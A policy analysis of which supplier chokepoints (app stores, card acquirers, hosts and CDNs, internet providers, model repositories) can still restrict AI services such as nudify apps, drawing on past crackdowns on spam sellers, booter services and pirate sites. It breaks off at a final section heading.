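# Which enforcement points still work when AI services change how they reach users

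## How an AI service reaches its users and where it can be cut off

An online AI service consists of a model running on computers in a data center and the systems customers use to find it, connect to it, sign in and pay. The company behind the service rarely owns all of this. It rents servers, hires another firm to relay its web traffic, takes money through a bank or an app store, and relies on its customers' internet providers for the connection. Any of these suppliers can refuse to continue, either by its own choice or under pressure from a regulator, court or prosecutor. A chokepoint, or enforcement point, is a supplier that a service needs and that an authority can press to cut the service off.

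Authorities have most reason to work through suppliers when the operator of a service is anonymous or abroad. The weakness of this method is that the operator or its users may replace the lost supplier or channel with another. Much of the best evidence on this comes from nudify services, which are apps and sites that use AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear naked. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind such images into 11 categories. It covers four enforcement points: app stores, payment processors, the platforms that store model files, and the hosts and other "critical service providers" that keep a site running. It omits a fifth, internet providers, which work for the user rather than the site but can block the site's address.

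### One request from a phone to a model and back

ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI publicly names several of its suppliers. People install the app from Apple's App Store or Google Play. The store also delivers updates and may handle payment, since OpenAI bills ChatGPT subscriptions through both stores as well as the web.

When the person types a question, the phone sends the service's domain name to a lookup system, usually run by the internet provider, and receives a numerical address in return. The provider then carries the question toward that address, which often belongs to a content delivery network (CDN), a company that relays and protects a website's traffic and often hides where the site's servers are. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of July 2026 names Cloudflare as the CDN for the company's business products and its API, the interface through which other companies' software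 uses its models. Okta, a sign-in company, checks who the user is. The question then reaches a data center where the model runs. The list includes Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as cloud suppliers. The answer returns to the phone by the same route.

OpenAI provides its own models, but many smaller apps have none and forward each question to an outside model provider. The provider works much like a host for these apps. If it closes an app's account, the service stops until the developer connects another model.

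Subscriptions on the website involve an acquirer, the bank or processor that gives a merchant an account for taking card payments. OpenAI's list does not include a card processor.

The app store is involved when a user installs or updates the app, and the acquirer when a payment falls due, so if either withdraws, people who already have the app can usually keep using it for a time. The internet provider, the CDN and the host take part in every request, so if any of them withdraws, the user's next request fails.

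### What each cut-off stops

App stores cut off a service by delisting its app, which means removing it from the store in one country or worldwide. Under Google's *Enforcement Process*, nobody can download a removed app from Google Play, and existing users may lose the ability to make in-app purchases. If Google takes the harsher step of suspending the app, they do lose that ability. If Google only limits an app to certain regions, people elsewhere who already installed it can keep using it but get no more updates. Apple is more lenient, at least with neglected apps. According to its *App Store Improvements* page, a removed app stays fully functional for current users, who can still make purchases. That page covers apps that nobody has updated or downloaded for years, so it is weak evidence of how Apple treats an app it removes for abuse.

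Removing an AI app from a store blocks new downloads there and sometimes cuts off store revenue, but it does not stop the service. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek paused downloads of its chatbot in South Korea while it dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns. The pause did not affect people who already had the app or who used DeepSeek on a computer, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). About 1.2 million South Koreans had used it on smartphones in one week of the previous month. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a companion chatbot from the Chinese company MiniMax, after reports of sexual messages to children. Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, put its users at 11 million a month. Google Play, where people had downloaded Talkie more than 50 million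 times, was still offering it that week, according to IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

An acquirer, the company that handles a merchant's card payments, can end a service's card sales by closing its account, but the website stays up and free users are unaffected. Losing card sales still matters a great deal to a nudify service, which usually offers one to five free images and then sells credits at $0.10 to $0.50 an image. That price range comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of 181 nudify sites. The study found references to the payment processor Square on 39 of the sites and to PayPal on 20, but a logo on a page does not prove that the site holds an account. It traced payments more closely on 28 sites and found card options that ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries.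 At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency inside the messaging app Telegram that people can buy through Apple or Google. An app store can therefore handle payments for a service that has no app in the store.

Hosts and CDNs come closest to being able to shut a service down completely. A host that closes an account takes the service down for old and new users, on the website and in every version of the app, until the operator has moved elsewhere. An accident on November 18, 2025 showed the effect of losing a CDN. According to Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), a change to a database's permissions set off a failure in Cloudflare's network, and visitors to its customers' sites got an error page. ChatGPT was among the sites affected, according to Bloomberg's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025). The outage is good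 evidence that these sites depended on Cloudflare at that moment, but it doesn't show how long an operator would take to replace a CDN that had dropped it permanently.

Nudify sites rely on the same few companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 104 of its 181 sites behind Cloudflare and another 28 behind Vercel, a web hosting company. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos reviewed 85 sites in 2025 and found Amazon or Cloudflare serving 62 of them and Google's sign-in button on 53. A few decisions at these companies could disrupt much of the market. The Institute expects the disruption to be short unless providers coordinate, because operators can use the same modern tools to redeploy quickly with a competitor. It also stresses that it has no evidence the providers know what these customers do.

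In DNS and ISP blocking, internet providers make a site unreachable by refusing to look up its name or to carry traffic to it. This cuts off both existing and new users, along with the revenue they bring, but only among customers of the providers that apply the block. Geoblocking, in which a service itself refuses users who appear to be in a given country, looks much the same from outside. On April 1, 2026, 163 of the Institute's 181 sites appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom, but this test alone cannot show who blocked the other 18.

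The fifth point, the model repository, is a site that hosts model files for download, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. It matters because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Many of the files are small, such as LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which are add-on files that adapt a base model to one subject or style. Making a LoRA that reproduces a particular person's face takes only a handful of photographs.

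*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how a repository can restrict a file it hosts. In 2022 a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board, to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive at first offered to keep the file up with more warnings if the uploader switched off the features that let visitors try the model in a browser or deploy it with one click. People would still have been able to download the model. The company later blocked access altogether, which stopped new downloads from the site but not the use of copies people already had.

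Removing a model from a repository also has an uncertain effect on commercial services built on open-weight models. An operator with its own copy of the file can keep using it after the repository deletes it. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which file a service uses. Ding and colleagues point out that nudify sites do not disclose which models they run.

### Three ways out

Sideloading, or installing an app from outside the phone maker's official store, removes the need for a store listing but leaves the phone maker some control. Google can block the installation of apps it knows to be harmful, and it has told developers to register apps they distribute outside its store to keep them installable on certified Android phones. A sideloaded chatbot still sends users' questions to the same servers as the store version.

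A web app needs no installation file because the user opens it in a browser. A progressive web app (PWA) is a website that a user can install on a phone's home screen and use like an app, without a store. Many services already have a website when a store acts against their app. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, reported that Talkie remained available on the web and that copies already on iPhones kept working. Similarly, in January 2026, after an outcry over sexualized images of women and children, the social network X limited use of Grok on its platform to paying subscribers. Journalists found that free users could still reach the same image generator through the website and mobile app of Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

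An operator that relied on Apple or Google to collect subscriptions needs its own acquirer to process card payments once it leaves the app store. Avoiding enforcement at the store therefore makes the acquirer a more important enforcement point.

A user who downloads an open-weight model no longer needs a service, so no host, CDN, acquirer or internet provider takes part in later requests. Hardware limits which models the user can run. In early 2025, according to *Beyond Release* (2025), running DeepSeek's full V3 model required eight data-center processors costing at least $256,000, whereas a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also run locally. A user who wants a model too large for a home machine can rent a server, but then depends on a host and a card payment again.

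| Enforcement point | What a cut-off stops | Sideloaded app | Web app | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | New installations, sometimes store purchases | Bypassed, but the phone maker may block installation | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Payment processor | Revenue | Not bypassed | Not bypassed | Bypassed on the user's own hardware |
| Host or CDN | The whole service | Not bypassed | Not bypassed | Bypassed on the user's own hardware |
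| Internet provider | Access in one country | Not bypassed | Not bypassed | Bypassed after the download |
| Model repository | New downloads of a file | No effect on a copy the operator holds | No effect on a copy the operator holds | Bypassed only by those who have a copy or find another source |

An operator can also change its host, payment acquirer or domain name, but each is a separate change that takes money and time and loses customers.

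### Who is doing the moving

How much this matters to an operator depends on what it wants. A company that intends to stay lawful and keep its paying customers has a brand, bank accounts, business clients and usually several products in the same stores to protect. It might prefer to settle even if it could move a delisted app to the web within a day. DeepSeek left its existing South Korean users connected, yet it agreed to strengthen its privacy protections before relaunching the apps. A supplier's refusal can put pressure on such a company even where it does little to block access.

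Nudify operators tend to prepare for being cut off. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found at least 12 clusters of domains under common control. Operators apparently use several domains in part so that losing one would not end the business. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. Direct visits, from people who already know the address, made up 52 percent of traffic to the ten largest sites. These visitors do not need an app store, but a forced change of domain would leave many of them with a dead link.

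People who run a model themselves have no customers, revenue or brand, but they do have suppliers of a sort. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) separates the people directly involved in making nudified images (forum members and tool providers) from the services that support them, including the forums, model hosts, file-sharing sites and makers of workflow software. Commercial sites and self-run models attract different people. In the Institute's data, posts on X contained 5,745 direct links to commercial nudify sites, while the message board 4chan and the messaging app Telegram mostly led users to guides and open-source software. The counts cover only December 2025 to March 2026, and they cannot show how many customers of a commercial site would learn to run a model if the site closed.

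### What it means for an enforcement point to survive

An enforcement point survives if, after substitution, the service is still unavailable, is much smaller, or has had to change its behavior. Removal from one channel is not enough to show this. In March 2026 the Institute could easily find nudify apps in both big app stores, and by June the same search terms no longer brought them up. But the apps' users could still reach the 181 websites, which had some 40 million unique visitors a month, so the search results alone don't show whether the stores survive as an enforcement point. A fair test measures a service's users or income across all its channels, some weeks or months after the cut-off, when the operator has had time to move.

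A change in a service's behavior is harder to credit to any one supplier. By the spring of 2026, Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling requests on X to undress women, although users posted more than 15,000 such requests in March. In April it became public that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from the App Store. Governments and the press were also pressing xAI at the time, so Apple's threat was at most one of the causes.

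An enforcement point can also work against one service while the same activity continues elsewhere. If a nudify site loses its host and never returns, the host was an effective enforcement point against that site. But if the site's customers move to a competitor (displacement), the number of abusive images may hardly fall.

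## What theory says makes an enforcement point hold

Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), an influential early article on enforcement through third parties, is about professionals, such as lawyers and accountants, whose help a dishonest client needs. It defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant who will not sign false accounts can stop a fraud, and the threat of liability gives the accountant a reason to refuse.

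### Kraakman's four conditions

Reinier Kraakman set four conditions for forcing gatekeepers to act, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse these people.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
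4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, whose own dealings with the gatekeeper become slower or more difficult.

Nudify services easily meet the condition on seriousness and deterrence, because the harm is grave and many operators hide behind several domains and foreign companies. It is less clear whether their suppliers lack their own reasons to refuse them. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo attribute the legal immunity of American platforms partly to a belief among courts and legislatures that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily. The nudify market offers little support for that belief, since two mainstream companies, perhaps unknowingly, serve most of the sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined.

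How hard it is for a gatekeeper to detect misconduct depends on how closely it deals with its customers. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct to the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away people who fail a simple test, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence its behavior. An app store that reviews each version of an app has some of a chaperone's knowledge. A host or CDN can usually act only as a bouncer, dropping a site after someone complains. Detection is particularly hard for cloud companies that sell access to AI models. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that identity checks for AI training typically apply to large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs, whereas requests to a finished model are small, very numerous and often generated by software.

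Whether an enforcement point survives depends most on the condition of reliable prevention. A gatekeeper can prevent misconduct only if the wrongdoer cannot do without its service and the gatekeeper is willing to withhold it. But the wrongdoer can choose whom to ask, so if 100 accountants refuse to sign false accounts and one agrees, the fraud goes ahead. The condition therefore has to hold across the whole market, and it is not enough for an authority to make one supplier comply.

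Some online suppliers compete for the customers that others refuse. *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (Clayton, Moore and Christin, 2015) describes "bullet-proof" hosting companies, which charge considerably more than ordinary hosts and boast that they ignore abuse complaints. Some abusive sites end up with careless hosts only because careful hosts keep removing them.

A wrongdoer may also operate without a gatekeeper. Zittrain's example is Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 2005. The decision had no practical effect on the distribution and use of file-sharing software, since the newest programs connected users directly and often had no central service to shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to software authors and to the devices that run their programs. Downloaded open-weight models also leave regulators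 without a central service to shut down.

### The case for payment companies

Mann and Belzley (2005), in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, applied the gatekeeper idea to several kinds of internet company. They argued that the law should place responsibility on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the misconduct most cheaply. In their view, the internet had made intermediaries more likely to be that party. It was easier to identify the companies that handled a large class of transactions, and cheaper for those companies to monitor their users. Users were also more anonymous, which made legal action against them less effective.

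Mann and Belzley considered three legal tools. A court could award damages against the intermediary, the law could require it to remove material after proper notice, or a "hot list" scheme could require it to avoid helping certain named parties do business. They then examined each kind of misconduct separately, including, for example, what internet providers and payment companies could do about gambling.

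Mann and Belzley considered payment companies a particularly effective target because the market is highly concentrated and illicit businesses struggle to switch to another way of being paid. Belzley gave an example in a summary of the work posted by McCullagh (2005). Payment companies had just reached an agreement with law enforcement officials, led by Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, to end cigarette sales over the internet. Mann and Belzley were less optimistic where users could distribute material directly to one another, and they saw less need for liability over viruses and hacking because companies already had strong commercial reasons to fight them.

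Mann and Belzley's argument for enforcing through payment companies depends on how hard it is to relocate, which is Kraakman's reliability condition applied to one market. They wrote before Bitcoin, and a seller can now accept cryptocurrency without an acquirer. How much this weakens their argument depends on how many customers are willing to pay that way.

### The cost of pressing intermediaries

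Kreimer (2006) opposed much of this approach in *Censorship by Proxy* because of its effect on lawful speech. An intermediary has little reason to contest a doubtful demand, since it earns little from any one customer and the customer bears most of the loss. It is therefore "almost always cheaper to drop a marginal website than to employ counsel". An intermediary may also mistake a family photo album for child pornography, and it offers none of the procedural protections of a court.

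Kreimer cites Pennsylvania, where officials asked internet providers to block about 400 addresses that the officials said contained child pornography. In all but one instance, providers complied without waiting for a judge's decision. A federal court later found that they had also blocked about 1.2 million innocent websites, or some 3,000 for every target. Dogan's *Internet Payment Blockades* raises a similar concern about payment companies, which have a commercial reason to keep legitimate merchants but may find closing a doubtful account easier than paying for an expensive investigation.

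These objections matter less for a site whose only function is to undress people in photographs than for a repository with many lawful models or a general chatbot that a minority of people misuse. Large costs to innocent users could also make an enforcement point less durable, because courts and the public may turn against it even when it works. Kreimer gives good reasons to expect that an authority can get a supplier to drop a customer, but those reasons don't show whether the customer will then find another supplier.

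### Why a large market share is not enough

A company's large share of the sites doesn't show that enforcement there will hold, though arguments for a particular enforcement point often begin with a count, such as the number of nudify sites behind Cloudflare. A large share makes enforcement convenient because there is only one company to persuade. But nudify operators may use Cloudflare for the same reasons everyone else does, and they may be able to switch to another company if it refuses them.

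Clayton and colleagues set out four steps for deciding whether a concentration is a good target. The first is to check that the concentration is real. PhishTank, a public list of fake websites used to steal passwords, contained about 40 percent of all such addresses but every one that imitated PayPal, so studies that relied on it exaggerated how much criminals concentrated on PayPal.

The researcher then looks for a structural reason why the criminals cluster. Criminal websites have difficulty receiving payments, so a cluster at a few banks probably means they have few alternatives. If criminals cluster at one domain seller because it is cheap, and that seller refuses to serve them, their costs rise slightly and they scatter among its competitors, where they may be harder to track.

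The next step is to predict how the criminals will respond, and the last is to judge whether anyone will carry out the plan. Police who are promoted for arrests or solved cases may prefer many small website takedowns to one difficult case against a payment processor.

How an AI service's operator responds to enforcement depends mainly on how many other suppliers would accept the operator, how much money and time switching takes, and whether the authority can also reach the alternatives. A 2011 study of spam-advertised drugs picked payments as the most promising place to intervene because of the first two factors.

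China's domain registry is a good example of limited reach, because it had complete control only over its own addresses. It began checking the identity of people who registered .cn addresses, limited the number each person could hold and raised the price about tenfold. Abusive .cn registrations practically stopped, according to Clayton and colleagues, but the spammers moved to Russia's .ru, which the Chinese registry did not control, at slightly higher cost.

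An authority can sometimes extend its reach by putting pressure on a supplier's own suppliers. *Upstream Providers*, by the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes this as a danger to free speech, since a censor that meets resistance at one company can try the next one up the chain. This can help enforcement because one company higher up may serve many of the alternative suppliers. In card payments, for example, a merchant can choose among many acquirers, but they all depend on a few card networks, whose rules apply to each of them.

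### How long a service stays down

A simple illustrative model, not based on measurements, shows how switching time affects downtime. Suppose an authority repeatedly cuts off a service. Each time, the operator needs *s* days to restore service through a new route, and the authority then needs *d* days to find that route and get the supplier to close it. The service is down for *s* days out of every *s* + *d*, or *s*/(*s* + *d*) of the time.

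Suppose the authority takes two days. If a new card account takes five days to open, the operator cannot take card payments for 5/7 of the time, or 71 percent. If a new domain takes a tenth of a day, the site is unreachable for 0.1/2.1 of the time, or 5 percent. The authority's own speed matters as much as the operator's:

| Time to replace what was lost | Authority needs 2 days | Authority needs 30 days |
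|---|---|---|
| 5 days (a new card account) | 71% | 14% |
| 0.1 day (a new domain, or a spare card account) | 5% | 0.3% |

An authority that needs a month for each order therefore achieves little even against card accounts. To keep a site down half the time by targeting its domains, it would have to find and close each new one within 2.4 hours.

Spare accounts defeat this kind of enforcement. A new account still takes five days to open, but an operator who can switch to a spare in a tenth of a day is without card payments 5 percent of the time instead of 71 percent. One account in use and three in reserve allow about eight days of nearly uninterrupted sales, which is long enough to open another. The authority can respond by finding all the accounts before closing any. It can also act against the merchant instead of the account, as in Mann and Belzley's hot list, but this works only if the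 payment companies can recognize the same merchant under a new company name.

The model treats a service as fully restored once it is running again, but some users do not follow it to a new address. If 80 percent of users follow each move, 64 percent of the original users remain after two moves and about 33 percent after five. A domain seizure can therefore do lasting damage even though the site is back within hours. If each seizure takes two days, five moves take less than 11 days. Changing the acquirer has roughly the opposite effect, because sales may stop for days but customers keep the same address, and few would notice who processes the payment.

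New users can offset some of these losses. If the service gains new users equal to 10 percent of its original number between moves, it levels off at 40 to 50 percent of its original size. So cutting off sources of new users, such as search results or an app store, should make each forced move more damaging. The model covers only one service, so it leaves out users who switch to competitors.

### What to expect at each of the five points

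App stores have few close substitutes, since Apple and Google control installation on most phones, but the stores don't control a service's website. Delisting should therefore stop most new installations, while total use falls much more slowly as existing users change phones or lose interest. Use should fall fastest for an app that people find through store searches and that has no well-known website. A company with other products in the store may change its service to avoid delisting.

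Payment processors should be the strongest enforcement point against a service that depends on card sales, because opening a new account is slow and card networks can set rules for other acquirers that might accept the merchant. The effect should appear in revenue before user numbers, and should last only as long as someone keeps looking for the service's new accounts. If the theory is right, operators will hold spare accounts, use front companies or push customers toward cryptocurrency, and a service that is free or has an outside funder will be little affected.

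An ordinary website that loses its host or CDN has many replacements, some of them abroad, so it would probably return within hours or days, with some loss of users if its address changes. A service that runs a very large model should take longer to come back, because fewer companies rent out the necessary processors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists account suspension, limits on processors and refusal to deploy unlicensed models among the controls available to cloud providers, and reports that such controls are already in wide use. This is good evidence that a cloud company can cut off a customer, but it does not show that the customer would have nowhere else to go.

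When a blocking order covers every internet provider in a country, users can't switch to one that still allows access, and the Pennsylvania case suggests that providers comply readily. But users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another company's servers and needs to be set up only once. Use should therefore drop sharply when the block begins, then partly recover as determined users find a way around it. Casual users are more likely to stay away, especially if a permitted service does the same job, in which case much of the block's apparent success is users moving to that service.

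Model repositories should have the least control over people who already use a model. Anyone with a copy can upload it elsewhere, so each download adds a possible source, and early removal should matter far more than late removal. An obscure LoRA of a private person, with a few dozen downloads, may become hard to find after removal, while a popular base model will probably reappear within days. Even then, removal could reduce use among beginners, who rely on a repository's search page and instructions and may not know where else to look.

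## What crackdowns on spam sellers, pirate sites and attack-for-hire services showed

Banks, courts and police cut off online businesses through their suppliers well before nudify services appeared, and researchers measured some of the results. Counterfeiters who advertised by spam lost their card accounts, attack-for-hire services lost their domain names, and British internet providers blocked pirate sites. These businesses didn't offer AI, but they relied on the same kinds of supplier as nudify services.

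### Where spam sellers had few alternatives

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the suppliers of shops that sold drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software through spam. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010 and had automated browsers visit the shops. About 69,000 domains led to only 45 sales operations, called affiliate programs. The spammers were mostly advertisers who earned a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. The affiliate program designed the shop, took the payment and arranged delivery.

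To find out which banks the programs used, the researchers attempted 120 purchases from them with prepaid Visa cards. The card issuer gave the researchers the transaction records, which identify the seller's acquirer. Of the 120 purchases, 76 were authorized and 56 reached final payment. Sellers delivered 49 of those 56 orders.

The 76 authorized purchases went through only 13 acquiring banks. After weighting each program by how much spam advertised it, the researchers found that three banks handled payment for over 95 percent of the goods, with Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan alone handling over 60 percent.

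Levchenko and colleagues thought registrars, the companies that sell domains, were a poor target because spammers could easily switch between them, even though a single Russian registrar accounted for almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains. About 900 registrars sold the common types of domain, and many domains cost under $1 in bulk. Hosts were even easier to replace. Spammers could choose among thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers, and some hosts that ignored complaints charged as little as $30 a month.

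Banks were harder to replace. Few would knowingly accept what the industry calls high-risk merchants, and opening an account directly with a bank took several days or weeks. Some payment processors offer a quicker route by letting merchants use the processor's own account, but the researchers could not find one that would do this in under five days. A seller without a spare card account would therefore wait about five days at best for a new one, which is the delay used in the downtime model.

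The researchers kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs still used the same bank. Many others had switched, mostly in January or February 2011, but almost always to a bank the researchers had already identified. The only new one was Bank Standard in Azerbaijan, and three large programs moved there from Azerigazbank, another Azerbaijani bank. Some sellers evidently had spare accounts, since one quickly tried two other banks after a payment failed.

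Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the few acquirers, the banks that process card payments for sellers, used by shops advertised through spam. They expected that test purchases could identify a new acquirer faster than a seller could find one. The study is good evidence that sellers had few banks to choose from, but it could only predict what would happen if the sellers' accounts were closed.

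### What closing card accounts did

In 2011 Visa classified online drug sales as high-risk, set stricter conditions for banks that served such sellers and raised its fines. In talks that involved the White House, brand owners and payment companies had also agreed on a quicker way to act against counterfeiters' accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the effect on 25 affiliate programs that sold drugs and 15 that sold counterfeit software. Their data covered 676 attempted purchases over two years, of which 429 succeeded.

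Each action began with a brand owner making a test purchase of its own product from a suspect site. The card network used the payment record to identify the seller's acquiring bank, then told that bank to deal with the seller or face fines, which increased with further violations. In nearly all cases, the seller stopped using its merchant account within 30 days.

McCoy and colleagues also tracked what happened after a seller's account went out of use, whether or not it had drawn a complaint:

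| Next purchase from the same seller | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Went through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints pushed drug sellers to different banks but did not make them more likely to lose card payments altogether. Software sellers fared much worse. The table includes only 16 complaints about them, but their own messages support the finding. In late November 2011, one program told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A participant in an underground forum about the trade soon reported that all the software programs had closed.

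The difference probably came from how thoroughly the brand owners acted. One large software company targeted every program and pursued each new account, so a bank that accepted such a seller could expect a complaint within weeks. Complaints about drug sellers were less comprehensive, and the drug trade was larger and more profitable. The software company's campaign was not the only cause, since one of the sellers' main banks collapsed in an unrelated Latvian banking crisis at about the same time.

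A forced move also cost sellers money. Banks that accept high-risk merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller that lost its account after a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars could forfeit this money, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

### How the sellers adapted

Some sellers kept spare accounts, as theory predicts. One drug program had accounts at four banks in the second half of 2011. Another used one account at a time and could not take orders while it switched accounts.

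Other sellers tried to recognize test buyers, because nobody could trace an account without completing a purchase. Over the two years, 14 drug programs called some customers to confirm their orders. Some demanded a scan of a driver's license or refused cards from certain issuers, and others sold only to existing customers.

Screening drove away real buyers too. After one program began requiring photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Screening also makes the table harder to interpret, since a refused purchase could mean that the seller had lost its bank or that it suspected the buyer.

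Sellers also disguised their business by using false merchant codes. Every card payment carries a code for the type of merchant, and in 2010 close to 90 percent of the drug purchases had the correct one. After Visa singled out the drug codes, the share with a false code rose to almost half, and then to nearly 70 percent in the study's last two months. This was risky for sellers, because many banks close miscoded accounts as soon as they find out, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

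Two software sellers kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand. Other sellers tried PayPal or Bitcoin, reportedly without success.

By 2016 specialist companies had taken over much of this work. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) described payment processors that served counterfeiters, filtered out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. These processors had become essential to the counterfeiters' profits. So the pressure on card payments was still effective five years after it began, but it had also created a market for evading it.

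### Seizing attack-for-hire websites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers and online gamers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, which greatly reduced their revenue and led them to switch to cryptocurrency.

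Police focused on the domain names of attack-for-hire services, known as booters. They seized 15 in December 2018, but the number of attacks recovered within weeks. One booter's operator had registered a replacement domain six months before the seizure and left it unused. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that three days after the seizure, the new address was among the million most visited sites in the world, and customers could still log in with their old passwords.

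A larger operation began on December 14, 2022, when the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then running. Police also arrested six people in the United States and one in the United Kingdom. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had worked with the police on the operation, recorded visits to the seized addresses and compared four sets of data on attacks. Of the 48 booters, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains from 11 booters, nine of which they had targeted before. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours.

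Seizures almost five months apart did little to keep booter sites offline, but they reduced traffic. Together, the replacement domains drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals, even though most had similar names and operators announced them on Telegram. Part of that drop comes from the 23 booters that never returned, so those that did return lost a smaller share.

Attacks fell less than the booters' web traffic. After the December 2022 seizures, the number of attacks dropped by 20 to 40 percent, then recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may explain only part of that drop, since attacks often decline around Christmas. The May 2023 seizures had no clear effect on attack numbers.

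The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both operations. New, smaller services made up the rest. Many customers already knew where else to go. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized domain also visited at least one other. The seizures hurt particular businesses, some permanently, but most of the activity moved elsewhere.

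The operation may have done more to change attitudes. On a large hacking forum, people no longer described booters as legal, and more of them mentioned the risk of arrest. Some operators who left the market offered their software for sale or looked for programming work. Britain's National Crime Agency had earlier spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning customers in the UK that such attacks were illegal. During the six-month campaign, attacks on UK targets stayed flat while attacks on other countries rose, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

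Vu and colleagues think it would be a significant success if booters became a tool for a few skilled criminals instead of a cheap service for anyone. The market has not disappeared. Police seized 27 more booters in December 2024, and *From Mirai to Gorilla*, by Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, describes a network of hijacked machines that offered attacks for hire from fall 2024 to summer 2025.

### Blocking one pirate site or many

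Under court orders, Britain's six largest internet providers, with 98 percent of the market, blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site, in 2012. They blocked 19 pirate video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, used records from people who had agreed to let a company track their browsing. For each block, they compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them.

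| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Down 80–95% | Up at torrent sites | Up | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Down 80–90% | Down at file-storage sites, no fall at torrent sites | Up | Up 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Down 88% | Down | No clear change | Up 7–12% |

All three blocks greatly reduced visits to the sites they covered, but after the 2012 block users went to other sites. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay cut their visits to it from 231 a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites, which help users download files from one another, rose from 80 to 103 a month. After the larger blocks, some people switched to paid services such as Netflix. Danaher and colleagues estimated that the 2014 block brought these services 44,000 to 60,000 additional subscribers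 a month.

They think the larger blocks worked by making pirated films harder to find. Some of the sites blocked in 2013 listed links to films on file-storage sites, and visits to those storage sites fell. Visits to torrent sites did not, though they should have if people had stopped because they feared punishment.

The size of the drop in total piracy is less certain. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, an earlier report on the 2014 block, Smith estimated that total piracy fell by 22 percent among affected users. Danaher and colleagues, including Smith, later found that those users' visits to unblocked pirate sites had already been declining slightly before the block, and they chose not to estimate the size of its effect on such visits. They followed users for only three months after each block, so some may have found new pirate sites later. The researchers' program received unrestricted funding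 from the Motion Picture Association of America, though they say it had no control over the work.

Legal alternatives to piracy also changed between 2012 and 2014, along with the number of blocked sites. Netflix had entered the British market only in January 2012, so it was better established by the time of the larger blocks.

Danaher and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies and found that removing pirated files did more than removing links to them. When US authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material, digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. Closing Kino.to, a popular German site that only listed links, did not increase legal viewing, and new link sites soon replaced it.

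### What carries over to AI services

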